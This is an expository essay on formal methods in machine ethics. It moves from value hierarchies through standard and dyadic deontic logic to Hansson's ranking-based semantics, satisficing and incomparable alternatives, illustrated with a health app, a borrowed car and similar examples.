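# From values to norms to permitted actions: formal methods in machine ethics

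## Values, norms and permitted actions: the terms and the problem

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build machines whose own decisions take right and wrong into account. The wider field of AI ethics also covers how people should design and use such machines. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched the literature for ethical machines that had been built, or described in enough detail to build, and found 48. They use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An aircraft autopilot is an implicit ethical agent because its designers made it safe without giving it premises about safety from which it could reason. An explicit ethical agent has such premises in its program and uses them to decide.

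A later survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, also covers explicit agents. One of the open questions they list is how to translate a given account of ethical conduct into something an agent can run. One answer is to derive norms from values and have a program work out which actions the norms allow. This approach uses formal methods, meaning logic and mathematics exact enough for a computer to carry out.

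### The terms in one everyday case

Suppose a phone app takes its user's blood pressure every evening. The app can then send the reading to the user's doctor, send it to a medical research group, keep it on the phone, or ask the user what to do.

A value is a standard, such as privacy or health, by which people judge actions or outcomes better or worse. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, warns against equating values with whatever people find important, since some people find it important to treat other races differently and that does not make discrimination valuable. A value has to supply a reason to respond positively to something. He applies this test to a car in lecture slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals. The car's safety is some reason to respond to it positively, but its being red probably is not.

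A norm is a rule that makes a kind of action obligatory, permitted or forbidden under stated conditions, for example "The app must not send readings to anyone the user has not approved." The norms in force for an agent, with any priorities among them, form its normative system. The actions that this system does not rule out in a given state form the agent's acceptable set. If the user has approved only the doctor, sending a reading to a research group is outside the acceptable set.

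For a system to follow a norm it stores, something has to connect that norm to its choice of action. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can represent the prohibition on running a red light without having any mechanism that prevents the violation. The threat of a penalty helps deter people, but a machine cannot suffer from punishment as a person does. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that storing the content of written or formal norms is not enough to align a system with them.

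### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It usually takes obligation as basic and defines the other two from it. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", where p is any statement, such as "the app encrypts the reading". Then:

- P p (it is permitted that p) means ¬O¬p: there is no obligation that p be false.
- F p (it is forbidden that p) means O¬p: there is an obligation that p be false.

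Under this definition, an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. This is a weak kind of permission because no norm has to expressly allow the act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), whose latest substantive revision dates from November 2026, describes standard deontic logic as the most cited and studied system of the kind. The system has three axioms:

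- Every tautology of ordinary propositional logic holds.
- O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it is obligatory that q holds whenever p does, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- O p → ¬O¬p. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.

It also has two rules of inference. We can infer q from p and p → q, and if p is a theorem of the logic, so is O p. Most everyday reasoning about obligations uses the second axiom. For example, if the app must encrypt any reading it sends, and must send tonight's reading to the doctor, then it must encrypt tonight's reading.

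Logicians usually interpret these formulas by considering all the ways the world might be. Some of these possible worlds are ideal relative to the actual world (the encyclopedia calls them acceptable), meaning that everything obligatory in the actual world holds in them. A statement is obligatory if it holds in every ideal world, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. O p does not imply p, because people and machines break obligations and so the actual world need not be ideal.

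The semantics has one condition, that there is always at least one ideal world, and the third axiom follows from it. If O p and O¬p were both true, p and ¬p would both hold in that world, but no world can contain a contradiction.

That axiom causes problems when real rules conflict. If a clinic's policy obliges the app to report a reading and a privacy rule obliges it not to, a designer who enters both has a contradictory theory, from which every statement follows. Awkwardly, O p also implies O(p or q) in this system, so a duty to delete a record implies a duty to delete the record or publish it. The encyclopedia calls each of the distinctively deontic principles contestable, but logicians still use the system as the benchmark for judging others.

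### Three questions between a value and an action

Standard deontic logic starts when the norms are already there, and it ends with statements about what is obligatory. To get from "privacy matters" to what the app does tonight, a designer has to answer a question before the logic begins and another after it has finished. The whole chain looks like this:

1. Which norms do the values support? Privacy might support a norm of consent, a norm of secrecy, or both.
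2. What do the norms require here? The user has agreed to share readings with the doctor, so the consent norm does not forbid that, and it does forbid sending them to the research group.
3. Which available action complies? The app has a backup function that copies every reading to a company's server. Somebody has to settle whether a backup is a case of sending the reading to someone.

A mistake made at one step goes unnoticed at the next. A program that reasons correctly from a badly chosen norm will still choose a bad action, and a good norm doesn't help the user if the program fails to recognise the backup as a transfer.

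### Specification and deduction

The best-known account of the first link comes from engineering design, where Van de Poel proposed in 2013 that designers draw a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts his example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and the two norms that serve it are that a hen should have enough living space and that there should be laying nests. The norm about space becomes a set of measurable requirements, including at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

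Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, apply the hierarchy to privacy. In their example, stakeholders interpret privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Informed consent becomes a positive opt-in, so the system processes nothing until the person actively agrees. Confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it.

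Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for the sake of. Van de Poel uses "for the sake of" to cover several relations, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven set out. The lower element may be a means to the higher one, a goal whose achievement contributes to it, or something that merely enables it or removes an obstacle to it. For example, an opt-in screen is plausibly a means to consent, while a plain-language notice enables consent but does not itself constitute it.

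Van de Poel calls the downward steps specification and denies that they are deductions. In a deduction, the conclusion adds nothing to the premises, and anyone who accepts the premises must accept it. But someone can accept that privacy matters without having to accept an opt-in screen. As signs of this, Aizenberg and van den Hoven note that norms that specify privacy in one context may be insufficient or irrelevant in another, and that people who all care about privacy can reject the proposed breakdown of it into norms.

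The extra content enters at two points. Before specifying a value for a particular context, designers need a general definition of it, which Van de Poel calls a conceptualisation, and there is often more than one candidate. He works through three conceptions of privacy for a health app:

- If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can, store it anonymously if possible and delete it after a time.
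- If privacy is control over one's own information, the app needs a database that records what the user has agreed to share and with whom, and an interface for changing those decisions later.
- If privacy is contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only where the setting makes it fitting (to a doctor, say, and not to an employer), then designers must establish the norms of each setting beforehand and build them in.

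The hen example raises the same difficulty. In its account, the Delft institute asks whether another conception of animal welfare would have produced other norms, and criticizes the three-level diagram for leaving out the choice of conception. A listener at the lecture asked whether someone who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel granted that the question matters morally but said that his method does not cover it. The hierarchy takes the decision to build as given. He also suggested a more modest use for the hierarchy, which is to map disagreement. Stakeholders who draw different hierarchies can see whether they differ over the conception of a value, over a norm or requirement, or over trade-offs between values.

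### What a formal link can add

If the step from value to norm is not a deduction, it may seem that logic has no business there. But designers can write the missing premises down. For the health app they might run:

1. The app must respect the user's privacy.
2. Respecting privacy in this app requires that no reading leave the phone without the user's agreement.
3. Leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged does not count as agreement.

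These lines do imply that the app must not send readings based only on a pre-ticked box. The second and third lines state the judgement explicitly, so a critic can find it. Someone who holds that privacy is secrecy will reject the second line, because it lets data leave the phone whenever the user taps "yes".

*Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) describes a method of this kind, which connects values, norms and requirements through modal logic (the family to which standard deontic logic belongs) and "counts-as" rules such as the one about the box. In *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019), the hierarchy continues downwards until the lowest requirements concern only the system's inputs and outputs, so an observer can check them without knowing how the system works inside. The method also requires norms comprehensive enough that fulfilling them can be taken as adhering to the value, which is a demanding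 requirement if Van de Poel is right about specification. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) links values to normative goals, and those goals to the tasks that a system performs while running. Each normative goal has a field for a formal specification, and one worked example is a goal of consent concerning a person's vital signs.

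Once the premises are in a formal language, a program can check every step of the reasoning, and the same premises and facts always give the same verdict. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) build on this in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They want robots to perform only actions that a program can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen. The proof draws on three separate sets of formulas: the ethical code, general truths about subjects such as time and action, and facts about the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. They prefer proof to testing because a robot may pass every trial and still misbehave the next time, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are.

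The premises may still not match the hospital. If the code wrongly classifies a procedure as permissible, or the floor plan is out of date, the error carries over into the proof's conclusion. Repeatability also depends on the premises. According to *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, people must redo the interpretation of values for each application, which takes significant expertise and may produce diverse results. Two teams could start from privacy and write different premises, and each would then get repeatable answers from its own.

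### Norms as constraints, values as objectives

So far, values have served only as the basis for norms and have played no part in the choice of action. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) also uses values to choose between actions. In its architecture, norms are constraints that an action either satisfies or violates, and values are objectives that an action serves to a greater or lesser degree. Among the actions that satisfy the norms, the agent chooses the one that best serves the values.

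In their notation an agent has a set of possible states S and a set of possible actions A. Each norm is a partial function that labels some pairs of state and action as forbidden, permitted or obligatory and passes over the rest in silence. What happens to the unlabelled pairs depends on a default that the designer chooses. Under a permissive default, everything that no norm forbids is acceptable. Under a restrictive default, only what some norm expressly permits or requires is acceptable. A value function v gives each action in each state a number, its degree of value promotion. The agent then chooses

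a⋆(s) = arg max v(s, a), over the actions a in AR(s)

where AR(s) is the acceptable set in state s, and "arg max" means the action for which v is highest. The table applies this to the health app, with invented scores for health benefit.

| Action tonight | Status under the norms | Acceptable, permissive default | Acceptable, restrictive default | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send reading to the doctor | expressly permitted | yes | yes | 6 |
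| Send reading to the research group | forbidden | no | no | 9 |
| Keep reading on the phone | no norm applies | yes | no | 1 |
| Ask the user about the research group | no norm applies | yes | no | 4 |

The app sends the reading to the doctor under either default. Under the restrictive default, it may do nothing else, not even ask the user a question.

Sileno and Zurek point out two limiting cases. If there are no constraints and the acceptable region contains everything, the agent is purely consequentialist. The app would then send the reading to the research group, which scores 9. If v is zero everywhere, the agent is purely deontic, and any acceptable action will do. With several values, the designer also needs a way to combine their scores into one, commonly a weighted sum.

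Under the permissive default, a norm that only labels an action obligatory leaves the alternatives in the acceptable set, because nothing forbids them. The designer must also specify that whatever is incompatible with an obligatory action is forbidden. In standard deontic logic, this follows from the definitions. In Sileno and Zurek's approach, it depends on which set of axioms the designer adopts.

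With that addition, the norms can leave the agent with no acceptable action. Suppose tonight's reading is dangerously high and the clinic's rules oblige the app to alert the duty nurse, but the user has never agreed to send the nurse anything. The clinic's rules make alerting the nurse the only acceptable action, and the consent norm makes it unacceptable, so the acceptable set is empty and the formula returns no action. Sileno and Zurek read an empty set as an unresolved conflict between norms. The agent must relax one of them, perhaps by looking at the values at stake. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the conflict, since that is also a decision. In standard deontic logic, the conflict would have made the whole theory contradictory, but here it appears in one state, where a program can detect it and call for help.

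The paper presents its formalisation as a sketch and reports no system that runs on it. For now, the formalisation is useful for showing where norms and values each enter a decision.

### Why use norms at all?

A machine that can score every action could drop the constraints and take the best one. The reasons for keeping separate norms are practical, because the formal difference between maximising value and following norms is small. Sileno and Zurek show that a value-maximising agent can be recast, with some loss of information, as an agent whose single obligation is always to choose the action with the highest value.

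One advantage of norms is speed. To weigh values for each decision, the app must estimate how each action affects health, privacy and any other relevant values, then combine the estimates. To apply the consent norm, it looks up whether the recipient is on a list. How much time a norm saves depends on its wording, though. A car can follow "do not exceed 50 km/h" by checking its speed, but to follow "do not endanger pedestrians" it must do all the forecasting that the norm was meant to avoid.

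Norms also make conduct easier to predict. A user who knows the consent norm knows what the app will do with the reading. If the app weighed values every evening, its decision would depend on scores the user never sees, and a higher estimate of the benefits of research could change it from one day to the next. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, adds that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate into behaving badly.

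Compliance with a norm is also easier to check. An auditor with the app's log and the list of recipients can find every breach of the consent norm. To show that the app had weighed badly, the auditor would have to dispute its estimates of outcomes, and some outcomes may not be visible for years. Sileno and Zurek argue more generally that others can assess prescribed conduct while it is happening, whereas consequences tend to come late and are hard to attribute.

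In the table, the consent norm excludes the action with the highest score, so the app's best permitted action scores 6 instead of 9. Part of that loss may be only a delay, since the app can ask the user and send the reading tomorrow. In other cases a rule fails the person it was meant to serve. Askell and Carlsmith give the example "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", applied even where this is not in the person's interest. They suspect that training a model on such a rule would teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They prefer judgement, with a small number of hard constraints that no weighing may override, which is roughly Sileno and Zurek's formula in ordinary language. They think firm rules make most sense where errors have severe consequences, where the agent's judgement may not be robust enough, or where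 a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A car approaching a junction in heavy traffic plausibly meets the first two conditions.

If the acceptable set excludes valuable actions, the norms that define it may also have stopped promoting the values they were meant to promote, or may never have promoted them. Sileno and Zurek therefore argue that norms should be assessed for as long as the system is in use. For the health app, this could start with counting how often the consent norm blocked a transfer that users were glad to allow once asked.

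## Deriving permission from judgements of better and worse

In Sileno and Zurek's formula, the norms come first, and values are used only to choose among the actions that the norms leave open. Logicians have also tried the opposite order, starting with a ranking of alternatives from better to worse and defining "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" in terms of it. If this works, a designer who has evaluated the alternatives needs only a definition to get from values to norms.

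### Obligatory as what holds in all the best alternatives

Standard deontic logic divides possible worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones without specifying what makes a world ideal. The usual approach is to rank the worlds and count the best ones as ideal, so that whatever holds in all the best worlds is obligatory. Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, notes that the ranked alternatives can instead be the combinations of actions open to one person.

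A ranking carries more information than a division into ideal and non-ideal, which helps when the ideal is out of reach. David Lewis (2000), in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy*, gives an example in a paper that first appeared in 1974. Take three worlds, from best to worst:

1. Nobody robs you.
2. Someone robs you, and someone else helps you afterwards.
3. Someone robs you, and nobody helps.

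The first world is the best, so it is obligatory that nobody robs you. Of the two worlds with a robbery, the second is better, so help is obligatory given the robbery. This does not make a robbery followed by help unconditionally obligatory, because the best world contains no robbery.

Logicians write O(q/p) for "it is obligatory that q, given p". The formula is true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. Because the operator takes two statements, this is called dyadic deontic logic. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) traces it to work from the late 1960s, including a 1969 paper by Bengt Hansson. *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Spohn, 1975) supplies axioms for Hansson's semantics and proves the system complete and decidable, so a program can in principle determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

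The definition assumes that there are best worlds. This fails if, for example, giving more to charity is always better, with no upper limit. Lewis offers a rule that still works in such cases: q is obligatory given p if some world with both p and q ranks above every world with p and without q. By this rule you ought to give more than 1 dollar, more than 2 dollars, and so on without end. Each of these obligations is sensible, yet no possible world satisfies them all. A program that chooses from a finite list avoids this problem, since a ranking of finitely many worlds always has a top.

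Exceptions cause trouble even in short lists of rules. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) discusses at length an example from the philosopher John Horty, which uses two rules of etiquette: do not eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers. By the first rule, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall. By the second, people do eat with their fingers in all the best worlds where asparagus is served. If asparagus were served in one of the best worlds overall, that world would also be among the best worlds where asparagus is served, so people there would both eat and not eat with their fingers. Asparagus is therefore not served in any of the best worlds, and it is obligatory not to be served any. Similarly, if a health app must not send readings outside the clinic,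 except that it must send them to a local doctor when the user travels, it follows that the user ought not to travel.

Parent repairs this by ranking worlds differently. Breaking a general rule no longer lowers a world's rank if a more specific rule that overrides it applies in that world and is followed. Eating asparagus with your fingers then ranks equally with having no asparagus and using a fork. A second ranking, by how normal a situation is, keeps the general rule from disappearing.

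### Obligations that follow from other obligations

Suppose that p entails q, meaning that q is true in every alternative where p is. If p holds in all the best alternatives, then q must hold in all of them too. So an obligation to do p always brings with it an obligation to do q. Hansson calls this property necessitation (others call it inheritance) and blames it for most of the well-known paradoxes of deontic logic. He gives these examples:

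- Ross's paradox: you ought to mail a letter, so you ought to mail it or burn it.
- The Good Samaritan: you ought to help the person whom someone has assaulted, so there ought to be such a person.
- The Knower: a police officer ought to know that Smith robbed Jones, so Smith ought to rob Jones. (Only truths can be known, so the officer's knowing it entails the robbery.)
- The paradox of commitment: you ought not to steal this car, so if you steal it you ought to run over a pedestrian. (The formula here is O(p → q), which follows because "if p then q" is true whenever p is false.)

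The Good Samaritan paradox depends partly on how one reads the sentence. *The limitations of Standard Deontic Logic*, a set of teaching notes from Ruhr University Bochum, derives the conclusion that the robbery ought to have happened from the reading on which the robbery is part of what ought to be. In Lewis's conditional form, the robbery is instead a given. This does not help with Ross's paradox, since every alternative in which you mail the letter is still one in which you mail or burn it.

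Some logicians accept Ross's inference. Their usual defence, as *Deontic Logics* reports, is that mailing the letter fulfils both the obligation to mail it and the obligation to mail or burn it, so the second obligation requires nothing extra. However, a person who burns the letter also fulfils the second obligation, and it seems odd to credit them with having done one of the things they ought to do.

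Hansson's own example is harder to dismiss. Someone is drowning, and you are morally required to take a boat without its owner's consent and use it for the rescue. Taking the boat and using it for the rescue entails taking the boat, so by necessitation you are obliged to take the boat without consent. Hansson objects that you are not obliged to take the boat except as part of the rescue. This could matter in a machine that stores derived obligations as separate goals. If the drowning person reaches the shore unaided, a planner that still has "take the boat" as a goal would take it needlessly.

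### Comparing actions directly

If "obligatory" means "present in every member of some set of alternatives", necessitation holds whatever the set contains. Hansson therefore drops that definition and ranks actions themselves. Here p ≥ q means "p is at least as good as q", and ¬p means not doing p.

He first sorts evaluative words by how they apply across such a ranking. A predicate is positive if, whenever it applies to one action, it applies to every action at least as good, as "good", "best" and "acceptable" do. A predicate is negative if, whenever it applies to one action, it applies to every action at least as bad, as "bad" and "worst" do.

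Hansson gives two counterexamples to treating "ought" as another positive predicate. In the first, you ought to return a borrowed car on time. Returning it on time after washing it and filling the tank is even better, but you have no duty to do that. In the second, you ought to visit your sick aunt. Visiting her and stepping into her flat with your left foot first is exactly as good, but you have no duty to do that either.

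Hansson (1991), in *Norms and Values*, had earlier turned such cases into a general argument. A duty can be split into two ways of fulfilling it, such as rescuing someone at sea at the risk of your life and doing everything you can short of that. You must do one or the other, but neither is obligatory by itself. At least one of them is at least as good as the duty to do "one or the other", so that one would be obligatory if "ought" were positive. The argument therefore rules out equating "ought" with either "good" or "best".

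His replacement compares how bad it is to fail to act. A predicate is contranegative if, whenever it applies to p and not doing q is at least as bad as not doing p, it also applies to q. In his example, if you ought to work hard, and being drunk is worse than not working hard, then you ought not to be drunk. This avoids the counterexamples, because failing to return the car on time is worse than merely failing to return it clean and full, so the duty to return it on time does not create a duty to wash it.

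With the usual definitions of permission and prohibition, Hansson's principle of contranegativity is equivalent to the simpler principle that anything at least as good as something permitted is also permitted. Suppose p is permitted and q is at least as good as p, but q is forbidden. Then not doing q is obligatory. Violating that obligation means doing q, and doing p is at least as bad. By contranegativity, not doing p is also obligatory, which contradicts the assumption that p is permitted.

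Hansson does not think the principle can be proved. He supports it with examples and the lack of counterexamples. The 1991 paper adds that an action can be too good to be required, as with heroic rescues, but cannot be too bad to be wrong.

### Which rankings give which rules

The principle does not determine which rules of inference hold for obligations. Hansson proves that this depends on the ranking. His theorem covers rankings that are complete (any two actions are comparable) and transitive (if p ≥ q and q ≥ r, then p ≥ r). Each row of the table pairs a property of the ranking with a deontic rule. Every contranegative "ought" obeys the rule if and only if the ranking has the property.

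| Property of the ranking | Rule for obligation or permission |
|---|---|
| "p or q" is never better than both p and q | If p and q are each obligatory, doing both is obligatory (agglomeration) |
| "p or q" is never worse than both p and q | If doing both p and q is obligatory, at least one of them is obligatory (disjunctive division) |
| p is never worse than both "p with q" and "p without q" | If p with q and p without q are both permitted, p is permitted (permissive cancellation) |
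| An action is never better than anything it entails | If p is obligatory and p entails q, then q is obligatory (necessitation) |

The first two properties together place "p or q" between p and q in value, which is reasonable. The last property is unreasonable because mailing the letter entails mailing or burning it, so "mail or burn" would have to be at least as good as "mail". Someone who rejects that ranking can keep agglomeration and drop necessitation.

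In Ross's case, suppose you can mail the letter, leave it in a drawer or burn it. "Not mailing" includes both leaving it in the drawer and burning it, while "neither mailing nor burning" includes only leaving it in the drawer. Since burning is the worst outcome, not mailing is plausibly worse than neither mailing nor burning. The duty to mail the letter therefore does not imply a duty to mail or burn it.

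However, this solution permits too much. If there is no duty to mail or burn the letter, then by the definition of permission you may do neither, so you may leave it in the drawer even though you ought to mail it. Likewise, if there is no duty to take the boat, you may leave it at the dock, where it cannot be used for the rescue. Any logic that drops necessitation and keeps the usual definition of permission has this consequence. A machine using such a logic should keep only complete courses of action that fulfil every obligation, rather than build its acceptable set from a list of individually permitted actions.

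Hansson's *The Structure of Values and Norms* (2001) treats logically equivalent statements as interchangeable, which leads to odd results such as what he calls the revenger's paradox. If John ought not to kill his wife's murderer, then he ought either to kill nobody or to kill only other people. Hansson accepts this because a logic without such substitutions would lose much of its simplicity and strength.

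### Why a ranking does not make obligations consistent

In standard deontic logic, p and ¬p can never both be obligatory. Hansson shows that no plausible ranking can guarantee this by itself. Take any action p that is at least as good as not doing it, and call an action obligatory whenever failing to do it is no better than p. Then p is obligatory because ¬p is no better than p, and ¬p is obligatory because failing to do ¬p means doing p, which is no better than itself. This "ought" is contranegative, meaning that if one action is obligatory, so is any other action whose omission is at least as bad.

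By this test, ¬p is obligatory, because failing to do ¬p means doing p, and p is no better than itself. But p is also obligatory, because failing to do p means doing ¬p, which is no better than p. If ¬p is the better of the two, the same argument works with p and ¬p swapped.

The ranking may be sensible, but the contradiction arises because the line between permitted and forbidden is so high that both p and ¬p fall below it. If the best thing anyone can do is worth 10, a standard of 11 forbids everything. To get consistent obligations, the designer must restrict where the line goes. Hansson does this in one of his theorems by requiring that the best form of the action at the cut-off be worse than the best alternative overall.

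### Maximising and thresholds

Suppose three things can happen with the borrowed car, with invented values of 10, 7 and 3. The table compares two cutoffs for permission.

| Alternative | Value | Permitted if you must maximise | Permitted with a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return it on time, washed and with a full tank | 10 | yes | yes |
| Return it on time | 7 | no | yes |
| Return it a day late | 3 | no | no |

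The maximising rule belongs to a long tradition. Hansson quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who equated what we are morally bound to do with what produces "the greatest possible amount of good in the Universe". Under this rule, you wrong your friend if you return the car on time but unwashed.

With a threshold of 5, the first two alternatives are both acceptable. Both include being punctual, so punctuality is obligatory. Washing the car is permitted and better than the alternative, but not required. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, and *Supererogation* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, describes them as "good but not required". Satisficing consequentialism holds that an act is right if its outcome is good enough. In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case describes how this view's lower threshold makes room for supererogatory acts.

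If "obligatory" still means "present in all the acceptable alternatives", the threshold does not block necessitation. If you ought to return the car on time, it still follows that you ought to return it on time or set fire to it.

The threshold may also make no difference to what a machine does. If the machine always takes the best acceptable action, as in Sileno and Zurek's formula, it will wash the car under either rule. The threshold matters when the machine has another aim, such as saving its battery. A maximising rule would still require it to wash the car, whereas the threshold lets it skip the wash without failing in its duty.

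### Actions with uncertain results

So far each alternative has had one known value. Now suppose you can stop at a car wash on the way. If the queue is short, the car arrives clean and on time, worth 10. If the queue is long, it arrives late, worth 3. Hansson considers valuing such an action by its best and worst outcomes alone:

v(p) = δ · (value of the best outcome of p) + (1 − δ) · (value of the worst outcome of p)

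The weight δ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher δ means a more optimistic view. Stopping at the car wash is worth 10δ + 3(1 − δ), or 3 + 7δ. Driving straight back is worth 7 for certain.

| Weight δ | Value of stopping | Threshold of 5 | Maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 | stopping is forbidden | you must drive straight back |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | stopping is permitted | you must drive straight back |
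| 0.7 | 7.9 | stopping is permitted | you must stop |

With the outcomes and their values held fixed, the verdict changes at δ = 2/7 under the threshold and at δ = 4/7 under maximising. A designer who picks the weight is therefore deciding what the machine may do.

At δ = 0 only the worst outcome counts, a rule known as maximin. Hansson points out that this is extreme, because one would have to be indifferent between a worthless piece of paper and a ticket in a two-ticket lottery with a prize of a million. Maximin also distorts duties. In the first car example, if you leave the car unwashed, you may be on time or late. The worse outcome is worth 3, which is below the threshold of 5, so not washing the car is forbidden and washing it becomes a duty again. At δ = 1 only the best outcome counts, and Hansson proves that this brings back necessitation. Intermediate weights do not bring back necessitation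 as a general rule, but a low weight can still distort duties. Leaving the car unwashed is worth 3 + 4δ, so with the same threshold washing remains a duty whenever δ is below 0.5. The rules that characterise intermediate weights are also so complicated that Hansson leaves a simple and plausible semantics as an open problem.

The formula also leaves out how likely each outcome is. If the queue is short nine times out of ten, stopping has an average, or expected, value of 9.3, but its weighted value is the same as before. The logic in *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) uses expected value instead. An action is obligatory if no available alternative has a higher expected value, and the logic currently treats every situation the agent considers possible as equally likely.

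One of Cignarale's test cases is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers do not know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Measured in lives saved, the average value of blocking shaft A is 5 and the value of blocking neither is 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. Hansson's formula gives the same result unless δ is above 0.9. The best-alternatives rule wrongly makes it obligatory to block one of the shafts, because in all the best worlds everyone survives because someone has blocked the right shaft.

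Expected value does not solve the problem of the washed car, because Cignarale's rule still requires the best action when every outcome is known. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also derive duties by maximising expected value, but they use a separate value function to measure success at the agent's task. The agent learns by trial and error to do this task, such as getting quickly from A to B, subject to a constraint in deontic logic. The method reaches a policy that no small permitted change would improve, although a better one may exist.

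### Where the threshold comes from

A ranking orders the three car alternatives but does not determine whether the line between permitted and forbidden acts falls between 10 and 7 or between 7 and 3. The ordinary meanings of "bad" and "wrong" do not settle this either. Hansson treats the claim that an act is wrong exactly when it is bad as only a rough approximation. For example, lingering at a restaurant table while others wait is plausibly bad but not wrong. He argues, however, that in a sufficiently rich moral language, every word like "wrong" applies to the same acts as some evaluative phrase of the right strength. This implies that a line exists, but people still have to decide where it is.

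A fixed threshold can also leave the machine with no permitted action. If a traffic jam leaves only options worth 4 and 3, a threshold of 5 forbids both. A relative threshold, such as half the value of the best available option, avoids this because the best option always meets it. It also permits worse actions when the best available option is worse.

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) argues that every version of satisficing he considers permits an agent to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose a neighbour is about to wash the borrowed car. If you send the neighbour away, the outcome is worth 7 instead of 10. That is still above the threshold, so satisficing permits this, even though you gain nothing and your friend doesn't get a clean car.

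The obvious repair is to permit less than the best only when the best would burden the agent. Bradley argues that such attempts fail too. *When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* proposes setting the threshold by the ratio of good done to burden borne, rather than by either alone. Sending the neighbour away spares you no burden, so a rule that includes burdens gives at least some reason to treat that case differently. A designer applying such a rule to a machine would first have to decide whose burden counts. A delivery robot makes no sacrifice when it takes a longer route, but its owner pays for the electricity and its customers wait.

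### Alternatives that cannot be compared

Hansson's theorem and the numerical examples assume that any two actions are comparable. Values such as privacy and health make this doubtful. Suppose the health app can either alert a nurse to a worrying reading or keep the reading private, and neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. Which actions are permitted then depends on how "best" is defined.

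Parent distinguishes two meanings of "best". An alternative is maximal if no other is strictly better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other. The two coincide when all alternatives are comparable. In the app's case, both alternatives are maximal and neither is optimal. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, studies a third rule, under which p is obligatory if some alternative has p and every alternative at least as good as that one also has p, and which does not mention best alternatives.

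| Rule | Verdict on alerting the nurse |
|---|---|
| What holds in all maximal alternatives is obligatory | The app may alert the nurse or not |
| What holds in all optimal alternatives is obligatory | Everything is obligatory, since there are no optimal alternatives to provide a counterexample |
| Goble's rule | The app must alert the nurse and must not alert her |

The first verdict leaves the app free to choose, although a nurse or a privacy officer may feel that it treats the choice too lightly. The second is useless to a machine. The third records a real conflict of duties. Goble proves that his rule gives standard deontic logic when all alternatives are comparable. When some are not, agglomeration fails, so the app has two conflicting duties but no duty to do both, which would be impossible. It still needs another way to decide what to do.

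According to *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic* (Innala, 2000), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to founding deontic logic on the thesis that what ought to be done is what is better on some scale of values. He argued that the thesis rules out unresolvable ethical conflicts, even though it is reasonable to believe that some exist. Innala replies that no deontic logic is neutral between all reasonable ethical positions, and that other philosophical logics are not neutral either. Goble's result supports a more direct reply, that a ranking excludes unresolvable conflicts only if it compares all the alternatives with one another.

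### Duties that do not rest on value

A more basic objection is that many duties don't depend on how good the alternatives are. *Arguing from facts to duties and conversely* (2002) argues that obligations often exist because of what has actually happened, and that ideal or optimal worlds are irrelevant to them. For example, you must repay a loan because you took it out, even though there may be no loan in the best of worlds.

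The conditional form answers part of this by taking as given that you have borrowed the money and looking for the best alternatives from there. But suppose the lender is too rich to miss the money. Giving it to a charity that would use it very well might do more good, yet many people would still say that you must repay the lender.

One reply uses Hansson's distinction between meaning and extension. "Wrong" and "worse than a certain standard" can apply to the same acts without meaning the same thing, because only "wrong" is used to tell people what to do. Someone who thinks that debts must be repaid regardless of how much good repayment does can therefore still use a ranking, as long as it places repayment high enough.

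*On the Two Faces of Deontics* (Johan van Benthem, Grossi and Liu) shows how to build such a ranking from a list of criteria in order of importance. In a standard example, the law forbids Smith to murder Jones, but says that if he does, he must do it gently. The first criterion is that no murder occurs, and the second is that either no murder occurs or the murder is gentle. Worlds without murder satisfy both criteria and rank highest. Worlds with a gentle murder satisfy only the second and come next, and worlds with a violent murder satisfy neither and come last. Applying the best-alternatives rule to this ranking yields both parts of the law.

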